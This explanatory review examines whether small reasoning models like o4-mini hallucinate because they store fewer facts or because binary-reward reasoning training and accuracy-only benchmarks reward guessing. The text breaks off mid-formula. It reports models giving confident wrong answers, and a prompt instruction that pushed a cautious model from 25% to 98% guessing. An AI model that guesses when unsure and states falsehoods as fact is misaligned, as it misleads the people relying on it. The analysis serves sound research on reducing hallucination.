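# Model size and reasoning training as causes of hallucination in small reasoning models

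## The o4-mini result and the two explanations

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state false claims as fact. The easiest form of hallucination to measure is a wrong answer to a short factual question from a model that cannot search the web, and most of the evidence is of this kind. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Companies sell these models in several sizes, and the small ones are cheaper and faster.

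In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, with a system card, the document in which a developer describes its safety tests of a new model. In the card, OpenAI (2025) gave results for both models and the older o1 on two tests of factual recall. PersonQA has questions about people, and SimpleQA has short questions on many topics.

| Test | Share of questions | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
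|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | answered correctly | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| PersonQA | answered wrongly | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| SimpleQA | answered correctly | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| SimpleQA | answered wrongly | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

On PersonQA, o4-mini gave false answers to 48% of questions, three times as many as o1, and it was right less often than o1 or o3. On SimpleQA, it was wrong nearly four times in five. One explanation is that o4-mini is small and can store fewer facts. But o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1 on PersonQA even though it also got more right, so a shortage of facts is unlikely to explain its errors. Something else seems to have changed between o1 and o3, and the leading hypothesis is that reasoning training rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. Both explanations could apply to o4-mini.

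### How developers make a small reasoning model

A model's size is the count of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. OpenAI has not published this count for any of these three models, so the claim that o4-mini is small is based on its name and OpenAI's description of it.

Training starts with pretraining, which gradually adjusts the model's parameters on an enormous quantity of text so that it predicts the next word better. The result is the base model. Most of a model's parametric knowledge, the facts it can produce without looking anything up, comes from this stage. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why some facts are so much harder than others. The training text has no labels for true and false, only examples of fluent writing. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a pet's birthday, so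 a model that has not stored it cannot work it out. Facts that appear only a few times in the training text are called rare facts, or long-tail facts. SimpleQA seems to consist largely of questions about such facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985.

Reasoning training is the part of later training that teaches the base model to think at length before answering. Developers have two main methods, which they often combine. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tries a problem, often in mathematics or programming, and an automatic check compares its final answer with the right one. A correct answer earns a reward, and the training makes the kind of reasoning that led to it more likely. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger model's outputs, in this case its written reasoning.

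OpenAI disclosed little about its own models. It trained them with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, through which they learned to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. In the system card's account of training, OpenAI does not mention distillation or disclose whether the models were ever rewarded for answering "I don't know", which would be the most useful detail here.

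### How the tests count an answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA. Human annotators wrote questions with a single, unchanging answer and then looked at four attempts by OpenAI models, which for most of the project were all versions of GPT-4. If none of the four was wrong, the annotator had to write a different question. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the team kept only the 4,326 questions on which the two agreed. After further checking a thousand of them, the team estimated that about 3% are flawed, for instance because reputable sources contradict each other.

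The annotators picked questions that a strong model had already answered incorrectly, so the scores are worse than they would be in everyday use. An accuracy of 0.20 does not mean that o4-mini would fail to answer four-fifths of people's usual questions correctly.

A second language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. An answer that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too, and that the model isn't totally sure, is also incorrect. An answer is marked not attempted if it doesn't fully give the correct answer but says nothing that contradicts it, as when the model says it doesn't know or advises the user to look it up. An abstention on this test therefore means declining to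 give a specific answer, and a wrong answer expressed with doubt is still marked incorrect.

Much less is known about PersonQA. OpenAI describes it as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people but has not released it, so outsiders cannot check how hard the questions are or how many of the reference answers are wrong. The card doesn't give the number of questions, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for the results.

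OpenAI calls the share of wrong answers the "hallucination rate", but the April card doesn't make clear whether this is a share of all questions or only of those the model attempted. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), from July, has a clearer definition, whether the model answered the question incorrectly, which suggests a share of all questions. Older figures for o1-mini, an earlier small reasoning model, also suggest this. OpenAI (2024) gave its SimpleQA hallucination rate as 0.60 in the o1 system card, while Wei and colleagues found that it answered 63.4% of all the questions wrongly, or about 89% of those it attempted. The rate is therefore a share of all questions on SimpleQA, and very probably on PersonQA too, since the cards use one definition for both.

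The July card also shows that the April figures for o3 came from tests without web browsing. With browsing, o3 answered 96.6% of PersonQA questions correctly and 2.4% incorrectly. Almost all the hallucinations in the table come from models answering from memory.

### Who proposed what

OpenAI said it expected o4-mini's poor performance on PersonQA because "smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more". These are two separate claims, and the second follows from the first only if small models still answer questions when they lack the relevant facts. A model with very little knowledge would hardly hallucinate at all if it declined the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI made much the same point five months later with the example of a small model that has no knowledge of Māori and can simply decline a question in that language, whereas a model with a little knowledge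 of Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer would be.

The card describes the rise in hallucination from o1 to o3 but doesn't identify a cause. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so produces more accurate claims and more false ones, but left the question of why it makes more claims to further research.

The suggestion that reasoning training was responsible came from outside the company. In April 2025, Neil Chowdhury, a researcher at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, hypothesized to TechCrunch that the kind of reinforcement learning used for the o-series might amplify problems that ordinary post-training usually reduces.

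*Why language models hallucinate* gave a reason why training might have this effect. If a model does not know someone's birthday and guesses a date at random, it has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If it says it does not know, it scores nothing. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will therefore score higher than one that abstains under any scheme that counts only correct answers. OpenAI illustrated this with o4-mini, which got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong in a later run of SimpleQA, and abstained on 1%.

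This argument doesn't fully explain the o4-mini result, though. OpenAI mainly criticizes tests and leaderboards that score accuracy alone, and that criticism applies to models of every kind. To explain the April table, one must also assume that the rewards in o4-mini's reasoning training scored accuracy alone, and that a habit learned on mathematics and code carried over to questions about people. Neither assumption is absurd, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed either.

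OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) noted that the first o-series models declined more questions than their non-reasoning counterparts, and proposed that a model might use its reasoning to recognise when it does not know an answer. If so, reasoning training should make hallucination rarer. Establishing the direction of the effect, as well as its size, therefore requires evidence.

In August 2025, after OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models, OpenAI (2025) offered another possible explanation. It said that its models may do badly without a browser because it trained them on the assumption that they would have one. This resembles the guessing explanation, since a model that can usually look things up has little opportunity to learn when to decline to answer. But it attributes the problem to a mismatch between training and test conditions, and it would apply to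 a reasoning model of any size.

### Separating knowledge from guessing

Some bookkeeping helps to keep these proposals apart. Let C be a model's accuracy, the share of all questions that it answers correctly, and W its wrong-answer rate, the share that it answers wrongly. Whatever remains, 1 − C − W, is abstention. Now take only the questions that the model did not get right, a share of 1 − C, and ask how many of them it answered anyway. That fraction is the guessing rate, g = W / (1 − C). Rearranged, it gives

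W = (1 − C) × g

This identity splits the wrong-answer rate into a part that depends on how often the model has the right answer and a part that depends on what it does when it doesn't. It holds for every model by definition, so it does not explain the rate on its own.

On PersonQA, o4-mini answered 36% of the questions correctly (C = 0.36), answered 48% wrongly and declined the other 16%. It therefore gave a false answer to three quarters of the questions it didn't get right (g = 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.75).

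To halve those 48 errors with the guessing rate fixed at 0.75, OpenAI would have had to nearly double accuracy, from 0.36 to 0.68. With accuracy fixed, it would have had to lower the guessing rate to 0.375, and the model would have declined 40 questions instead of 16.

The two explanations make different predictions. If a small model hallucinates because it holds fewer facts, shrinking a model should lower C and leave g roughly unchanged. If reasoning training rewards guessing, adding that training to a model of fixed size should raise g and change C little. Real models may well show less distinct effects. Wei and colleagues found that the larger model in each of two pairs was better calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. A small model may therefore be worse at detecting when it lacks a fact, in which case size affects g too. A long chain of thought might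 also help a model recall a fact it would otherwise have missed, which would raise C.

C is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, and it errs in both directions.

It is too generous because it includes lucky guesses. Let K be the share of questions to which the model really knows the answer, q the share of the rest on which it guesses, and r the chance that a guess is right. Then

C = K + (1 − K)qr

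W = (1 − K)q(1 − r)

g = q(1 − r) / (1 − qr)

The last line does not contain K, so in this simple model the measured guessing rate does not depend on how much the model knows. The measured rate is slightly lower than the true rate q whenever some guesses are correct and the model sometimes abstains. If one guess in ten were correct, o4-mini's PersonQA figures would correspond to knowing about 31% of the answers instead of 36%, and to guessing on about 77% of the others instead of 75%. The correction is negligible for birthdays but could be much larger for questions about citizenship, where a name gives a strong hint. Rewarding guesses would also raise C slightly, and that increase would look like a gain in knowledge.

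C is too strict because it excludes facts that a model has stored but does not produce. The model withholds some of these facts. In the August 2025 exercise, OpenAI asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for a short biography of Sarah Fisher Ames, a nineteenth-century American sculptor. The model replied that it had no reliable information about her, while o3 wrote a biography that OpenAI counted as correct. The refusal doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4 knew nothing of Ames or knew enough but was too cautious to answer. A model can also fail to recall other facts stored in its parameters when asked, and detecting these takes special experiments. In either case, a model can seem to know less than it does, and a change in its willingness to answer can be mistaken for a change in its knowledge.

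A gap of three or four points between two models is weak evidence, because o4-mini's own SimpleQA score was 20% in the April card and 24% in the September figures, and OpenAI did not explain the change. The gaps on PersonQA are several times as wide.

### Small models after o4-mini

OpenAI has since retired o4-mini. The model was due to leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled developer access to both o4-mini and o1 to end on 23 October 2026, and by November OpenAI had removed both models from its list of upcoming shutdowns. o3 is due to follow on 11 December. Researchers with ordinary access can no longer test all three models together, so they can't fill the gaps in the April 2025 comparison.

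Small models are still widely used. OpenAI added GPT-5.4 mini to ChatGPT in March 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and now directs developers who relied on GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano to gpt-6.1-terra and gpt-6-luna. Without web search, a small model has only its parametric knowledge to draw on, and the remedy for hallucination then depends on its cause. A model that lacks the facts needs more capacity or an outside source, while one that guesses because training rewarded guessing needs a different reward, which its developer could provide without making the model larger.

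## Theory: how limited capacity could produce false answers

A parameter can hold only a limited amount of information, so a model with fewer parameters has to leave more facts out. Researchers have measured this limit reasonably well. It is harder to show that a model will give false answers about the facts it leaves out, and several theorems since 2023 bear on this question.

### How much a parameter can hold

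Capacity is measured in bits. Picking one of M equally likely options takes log₂ M bits, so a choice between two options takes one bit. If we simplify by giving every month 28 days, a birth date in a known span of 200 years is one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possibilities, so specifying it takes about 16 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented facts to measure how much models store, because nobody knows how many facts ordinary text contains or how often each one appears. They generated up to 20 million imaginary people and drew each one's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random from fixed lists. Apart from the name, each person's details contain 47.6 bits of information. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote these details up as short biographies, choosing among 50 sentence templates for each detail, and trained models of 1 million to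 500 million parameters only on these biographies.

They then looked at the probability that a trained model gave to the correct details. A model that puts all its probability on the right birth date holds the full 16 bits. One that has narrowed the date down to two equally likely candidates holds 15, and one that spreads its probability evenly over all 67,200 dates holds none. The total over all the people, divided by the number of parameters, is the capacity ratio:

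R = N × [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

N is the number of people, P the number of parameters, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million) and S₀ the number of possible combinations of details. The losses p₁ and p₂ measure how little probability the model gives to the true names and details, so a lower loss means the model has stored more bits.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the ratio peaked at slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, whatever the model's depth or width, and never went above 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, it peaked at about 1. The models could also use the stored facts to answer questions. After Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half nearly as well as they could complete the original biographies.

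Some models divide their parameters among "experts" and use only a few of them for each word, which makes the models fast and cheap to run. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts per layer used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, but their capacity to store facts fell by a factor of only 1.3. The size of o4-mini is undisclosed, and this result means its price and speed reveal little about how many facts it could hold.

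Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used a different method and got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which have no pattern to learn and can only be memorised. They enlarged the dataset until the amount each model memorised stopped rising, and took that maximum as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit.

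The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) made a similar measurement with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. But capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in all three studies, which is what the size explanation requires. A model a tenth as large can store about a tenth as much.

### Why rare facts go missing

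At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can store 2 billion bits. If it stored only birth dates, at 16 bits each, it could hold at most about 125 million, not counting the bits needed for the names.

That capacity seems plentiful. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. SimpleQA's 4,326 answers, at a generous 50 bits each, would fit into little more than 100,000 parameters. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a calculation by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. The two estimates don't strictly conflict, because they cover different collections of facts and assume different amounts of repetition, but they show that the laboratory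 constants are only a loose guide to how much real knowledge a model can hold.

Repetition explains part of the difference. At 100 exposures, the billion-parameter model's limit falls from 125 million dates to about 62 million. It falls much further if the rest of the training text is unhelpful. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with "junk", biographies of 100 million other people who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. When junk made up seven-eighths of the text, capacity for the useful facts at 100 exposures fell by up to a factor of 20. A 20-fold drop would leave the model room for only about 3 million dates.

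The junk slowed the learning of everything else but didn't fill up the model, which learned almost nothing from it. More repetition recovered most of the lost capacity. After 1,000 exposures with junk, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without it. Marking the useful biographies with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. For a rare fact, the number of exposures and the surrounding text can matter as much as the number of parameters.

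Facts also compete for space with everything else a model learns. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) reason that if a model can retain only a fixed amount of information from its training, each bit it uses for grammar or arithmetic is unavailable for arbitrary facts. They argue that arbitrary facts get the leftover capacity, because common patterns reduce the training loss more and the model learns them first. In an experiment they cite, Pan and colleagues trained models on 400,000 synthetic profiles. Their largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was roughly 40% accurate on people who appeared only four times, while a model with 7.2 million parameters made up nearly all of its answers.

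So size does affect how many rare facts a model stores. Pan and colleagues' small model produced fluent false profiles, as one would expect from a model trained to write profiles. But this doesn't show that a small model has to produce false answers when it lacks the facts.

### Why ignorance alone is not enough

A small model can decline to answer when it lacks a fact. On SimpleQA, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than o4-mini's 24%, but abstained on 52% and gave wrong answers to only 26%. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 99% for o4-mini, so models with similar accuracy can give very different numbers of false answers.

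Some capacity arguments ignore the possibility that a model could say "I don't know". Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, point out that a model with a finite description can match only a limited number of the ways the world might be. For any model, therefore, some possible world contains a question that it answers incorrectly. This is true, but it applies to models of every size and doesn't indicate how often the errors occur. The argument also counts any output that differs from the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", so it shows only that no finite model can know everything.

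### The bound from facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a stronger result about base models. They consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as who had what for lunch. They also assume that the training text contains no errors, which makes the model's task easier.

The argument begins with the Good–Turing estimate of how much the training text leaves out. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the next sighting has about a one-in-five chance of being a new species. Similarly, the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of OpenAI's hallucination paper published in *Nature*, uses the share of training examples that occur exactly once to estimate the chance that the next example will be new.

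The next step uses calibration. In Kalai and Vempala's sense, a model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability really do make up about that share of natural text. Suppose a fifth of the facts in fresh text are new. A calibrated model then has to devote about a fifth of its output to statements it has never seen. It has no means of telling which of these are true, and plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that fifth will be false. For at least 99% of possible training sets, the simplest version of the bound is:

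hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and the facts have many plausible false alternatives. The proof also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Two calibrated base models trained on the same text, one with a billion parameters and one with a trillion, have the same minimum rate of hallucination. The bound therefore explains why base models would hallucinate about rare facts, but not why small ones would do it more.

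Size could still matter above that minimum. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear several times in the training data, such as the titles of published articles. They name limited capacity as one possible cause when a model does hallucinate about them. Miao and Kearns tested the bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) and found that the weights linking hallucination to one-off facts and miscalibration varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They chose not to treat the bound as an exact formula.

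The original theorem did not include questions or "I don't know" responses. OpenAI's 2025 paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" added both, so the training text sometimes answers a question and sometimes responds "I don't know". The minimum error rate is now the share of training examples whose question receives a real answer exactly once, again minus miscalibration and small corrections. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions, even though it can respond "I don't know".

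A model can avoid the bound's minimum error rate by giving up calibration. One that always responds "I don't know" makes no errors, but it imitates the training text so badly that its miscalibration is large and the bound sets no minimum for it. OpenAI accepts this and describes hallucination as inevitable only for base models. Pretraining keeps miscalibration low because a miscalibrated model could reduce its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Later training has other objectives, and GPT-4 was noticeably less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before. Since o1, o3 and o4-mini all went through such training, the bound sets no minimum error rate for them.

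Another result in OpenAI's paper allows for an effect of model size. It covers "poor models", where even the best member of a family of models cannot separate valid answers from invalid ones. If smaller models form a weaker family, their minimum error rate is higher. On multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no option to abstain, a model cannot get below this minimum by being miscalibrated. If "I don't know" is a permitted answer, the bound again includes a miscalibration term, so a miscalibrated model can go below the minimum.

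Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that a model that gives substantial probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. In their framework, a model that gives such statements no probability cannot hallucinate, so the safe policy is to assert only what the training text contained. Following that policy requires remembering the text, and a model's limited memory restricts how much of it the model can retain.

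### What limited memory does to the best model

Guo and Li study this problem as membership testing, the task of deciding whether an item is on a list. They assume a huge number of plausible statements, of which a small, random subset are facts and the rest count as false. During training, the model compresses the facts into a limited memory. It must then give any statement a confidence between 0 and 1 that the statement is a fact.

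The theory depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the facts follow no pattern, so the model can only memorise them. The second is that they are sparse, meaning that the share of plausible statements that are true approaches zero. Birth dates fit both assumptions fairly well, since each person has one true date and 67,199 false ones.

A counting argument dating back to 1970s work on compact data structures shows why limited memory leads a model to accept false statements. Suppose the model must accept every fact on a list of n facts. Each possible state of its memory accepts some share q of all statements. A state works only if it accepts all n facts, and the chance of this for a random list is about qⁿ. To handle any list, the model needs at least (1/q)ⁿ possible memory states, which takes n × log₂(1/q) bits. A model with b bits per fact must therefore accept at least a share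 2⁻ᵇ of the false statements.

With 10 bits per fact, a model would accept one false statement in 1,024. In the birth date example, it would accept about 66 false dates per person along with the true one. With 5 bits per fact, it would accept one false statement in 32, or about 2,100 false dates per person. Halving the memory makes false acceptances 32 times as common, so this result, unlike the bound from facts seen once, predicts that small models will do worse.

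A model short of memory could also forget some facts or be unsure about everything. Guo and Li's main theorem covers these possibilities. They prove that the least memory needed per fact equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, between the distributions of the model's confidence scores for facts and for false statements. They then find the best scores under logarithmic loss, which is −ln x for a fact given confidence x and −ln(1 − x) for a false statement given confidence x.

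The single best solution gives every fact the same confidence, gives that same confidence to a share 2⁻ᵇ of the false statements, and gives all other false statements zero. It never forgets a fact completely, because the loss for giving a true statement zero confidence is infinite. Intermediate scores are wasteful, roughly because a model should give zero to any statement it can recognise as false, and a statement it can't rule out looks the same as a fact. No confidence threshold can remove the remaining false statements without also removing every fact.

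Guo and Li tested the prediction by training very small models, with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters, to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. Some false strings received scores as high as the true ones, and the distributions came within about 12% of the theoretical minimum. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, an existing language model, on 10,000 real book numbers or made-up codes, and there the distributions came within 14 to 22% of the minimum. In that experiment each trainable parameter held less than 0.3 bits about the list, so a parameter count can greatly overstate the memory available for a particular set of facts.

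### How far the theorem reaches a model that can abstain

The theorem describes the best way to use memory under one particular loss, and its conclusion depends on how training weighs the two kinds of mistake. If facts as a group count as much as false statements as a group, the best shared confidence at 10 bits per fact is about 0.999, and the model is confidently wrong about the 66 false dates. If each individual statement counts equally, false dates together have 67,199 times the weight of true ones, and the best shared confidence falls to about 0.015. The model still can't tell the 67 dates apart, but with so little confidence in any of them it could reasonably decline to answer. Guo and Li advise putting more emphasis on rejecting false statements during training.

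Abstention also looks much more effective if the model may give up some of what it knows. Guo and Li treat this case with yes-or-no decisions, where a model can wrongly reject facts as well as wrongly accept falsehoods. They stress that in a vast universe of possible claims, no finite memory can eliminate false acceptances unless the model rejects everything. But dropping some facts can make false acceptances much rarer. A model with 10 bits per fact could drop half the facts and use 20 bits for each of the others, which would reduce its false acceptances from about one in a thousand to less than one in a million. A small model could therefore lack many facts and still rarely accept a falsehood.

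Guo and Li treat each statement separately, so a model can be confident in 67 birth dates for the same person. A model answering a real question has another advantage, because it could compare the dates and say it doesn't know if many seem equally good. Guo and Li's models were also trained on false statements labelled as false, which pretraining does not provide, so it is uncertain how closely a deployed chatbot would resemble them.

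Guo and Li's argument is the best of these for connecting size to false answers, but it depends on a training objective that penalizes losing a fact more than accepting a falsehood. If the objective penalized falsehoods more, a model with the same memory would do better to abstain. A reward that counts only correct answers, by contrast, doesn't penalize wrong guesses at all.

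## Theory: how reasoning training could reward guessing

Suppose training gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right. Guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Adam Kalai and colleagues prove in OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination that this holds however uncertain the model is. The grader must accept some answer other than "I don't know", and there are only finitely many plausible answers, so at least one of them has a positive chance of being correct and therefore a higher average score than abstaining.

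A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). A trainer who wants the model to answer only when p is above some threshold t should therefore set

L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6 points and should abstain. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2; the *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, has 3.) The rule describes an ideal model. A trained model may misjudge its own chances or fail to learn the best policy, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cautions.

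### An argument about tests

OpenAI applied this argument mainly to tests, not to reasoning training. OpenAI examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Developers use such scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so a model could become prone to guessing even if no single training step rewarded it.

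In the SimpleQA run in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, o4-mini again scored slightly higher on accuracy than the more cautious GPT-5 mini (20.6% to 16.0%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would pick o4-mini. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5 mini.

OpenAI then repeated the test with an added instruction saying that only correct answers would earn credit and that the model should guess if unsure. GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate jumped to 76.7%. Its guessing rate went from 25% to 98%, although its parameters, and so its stored facts, were the same. The instruction barely affected o4-mini, which was already answering nearly everything. An incentive to guess can therefore make a more cautious model perform almost exactly like o4-mini, though this doesn't show that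 o4-mini's training included such an incentive.

The gain from guessing was also small. Accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points and errors by 55.9, so about 9% of the extra answers were right. Deducting roughly a tenth of the credit for a correct answer for each error would have cancelled the benefit.

Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, OpenAI's co-author, has extended the argument to post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. He argues that these stages penalize "I don't know" as heavily as an error. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to reasoning training, where the standard reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know."

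### One training step

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models. The model writes several responses to the same problem, and a checker gives each one a reward. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, give the formula for the next step, which compares each response with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

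Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

For example, a group of eight responses might contain one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. Under the standard reward, the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer's advantage is 0.875/0.33, or about +2.65, and every other response gets −0.125/0.33, or about −0.38. The table compares this with a reward that deducts 3 points for an error.

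| Response | Number in group | Standard reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +1.68 |
| Wrong answer | 5 | 0 | −0.38 | −3 | −0.76 |
| Abstention | 2 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +1.07 |

Under the standard reward, training discourages an honest "I don't know" exactly as much as a false answer. It still favors answering overall, because the one correct answer outweighs the five false ones. The advantages of the six answers add up to +0.76 and those of the two abstentions to −0.76. With the penalty, training favors abstention instead. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that rewards built on such penalties can encourage accuracy and calibration together, and several teams have trained models with such rewards.

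The two rewards also differ when no response in a group is correct. Under the standard reward, every response earns 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Under the penalty, abstentions still score above wrong answers, so training reinforces abstaining.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can itself cause overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of events whose outcomes depend partly on chance. In a simulation, GRPO pushed predictions to the highest available value for events that were more likely than not and to the lowest for all others. They also trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of gene experiments. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency, was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. *AlphaBet*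 (2026), a paper on training models to forecast events, also drops the division but shows that the distortion can make predictions less confident as well.

This problem doesn't explain guessing on factual questions. When a question has one fixed answer and the reward is 1 or 0, the division multiplies every advantage in the group by the same positive number, so it can't change whether a response is encouraged or discouraged. It does give extra weight to groups in which nearly all or nearly none of the responses are right, so a lone lucky guess is reinforced more strongly. But the incentive to guess comes from the reward, and it would also exist under other reinforcement learning methods.

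### From mathematics to birthdays

The argument so far doesn't explain false answers about people. Bereket and Leskovec point out that reinforcement learning for reasoning has concentrated on mathematics and code. Even if a developer added questions about rare facts, the standard reward would hardly ever reinforce guessing on them. Eight random guesses at a birthday have about a 2% chance of including the right date. In the other 98% of groups of eight, every response earns 0 and the model doesn't change. The odds are worse for an obscure award with thousands of possible winners.

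A model's guesses are usually better than random, and 9% of GPT-5 mini's extra answers were right. The model probably had a fair idea of the answer to a few of these questions and no idea about many others, and training would reinforce guessing mainly on the first group.

The habit of guessing would therefore have to carry over from other problems. This is plausible because a model that gives up on a mathematics problem gets no reward, while an attempt often succeeds, and training adjusts many of the same parameters that the model uses to answer questions about people. But a training step directly encourages or discourages only the responses that the model produces. If a model never declines a mathematics problem, its groups of sampled responses contain no abstentions to discourage. Any fall in abstention on other subjects would then be a side effect of something else, such as a learned style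 of always finishing with a definite answer.

Damani and colleagues found some evidence of carry-over. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with the standard reward, once on mathematics and once on HotpotQA, a set of questions with accompanying paragraphs of evidence. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of these questions, so the model often had to answer without enough information. They then tested each model on unrelated question sets, including SimpleQA, and asked for its confidence. Calibration error rose from 0.45 to 0.49 after the mathematics training and from 0.40 to 0.46 after the HotpotQA training.

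These increases are small, partly because the base model was already badly overconfident. After the HotpotQA training, accuracy on the unrelated questions was 54% and calibration error was 0.46. These add up to 1, which suggests that the model stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer. The same sum for the base model is about 0.93, so training seems to have removed what little doubt the model expressed. But the experiment measured stated confidence, not abstention, so it doesn't show how often either model would have declined to answer if given the option.

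Distillation needs a separate explanation because the smaller model imitates text instead of earning a reward. If the larger model answers questions about facts that the smaller one hasn't stored, the smaller one may learn to answer confidently without knowing. The smaller the model, the more such questions it would meet, so size and training could together increase hallucination. OpenAI's paper cites a related result from Gekhman and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on new information could reduce hallucination at first but increased it later. This effect of distillation may be weak if the imitated reasoning is mostly mathematics, which requires few rare facts.

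### Li and Ng's three theorems

Li and Ng theorize instead that hallucination results from how reinforcement learning proceeds. They developed this theory after comparing twelve models and finding more hallucination in those with reasoning training. They too assume a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 for any other, but here p is the chance that an output sampled from the model is correct.

Their first theorem concerns the gradient, which determines how a training step changes the parameters. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the gradient is zero when the sampled answer is wrong. When the answer is right, Li and Ng treat the gradient as a fixed vector v. Its mean is then pv, and its variance is

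p(1 − p)‖v‖²

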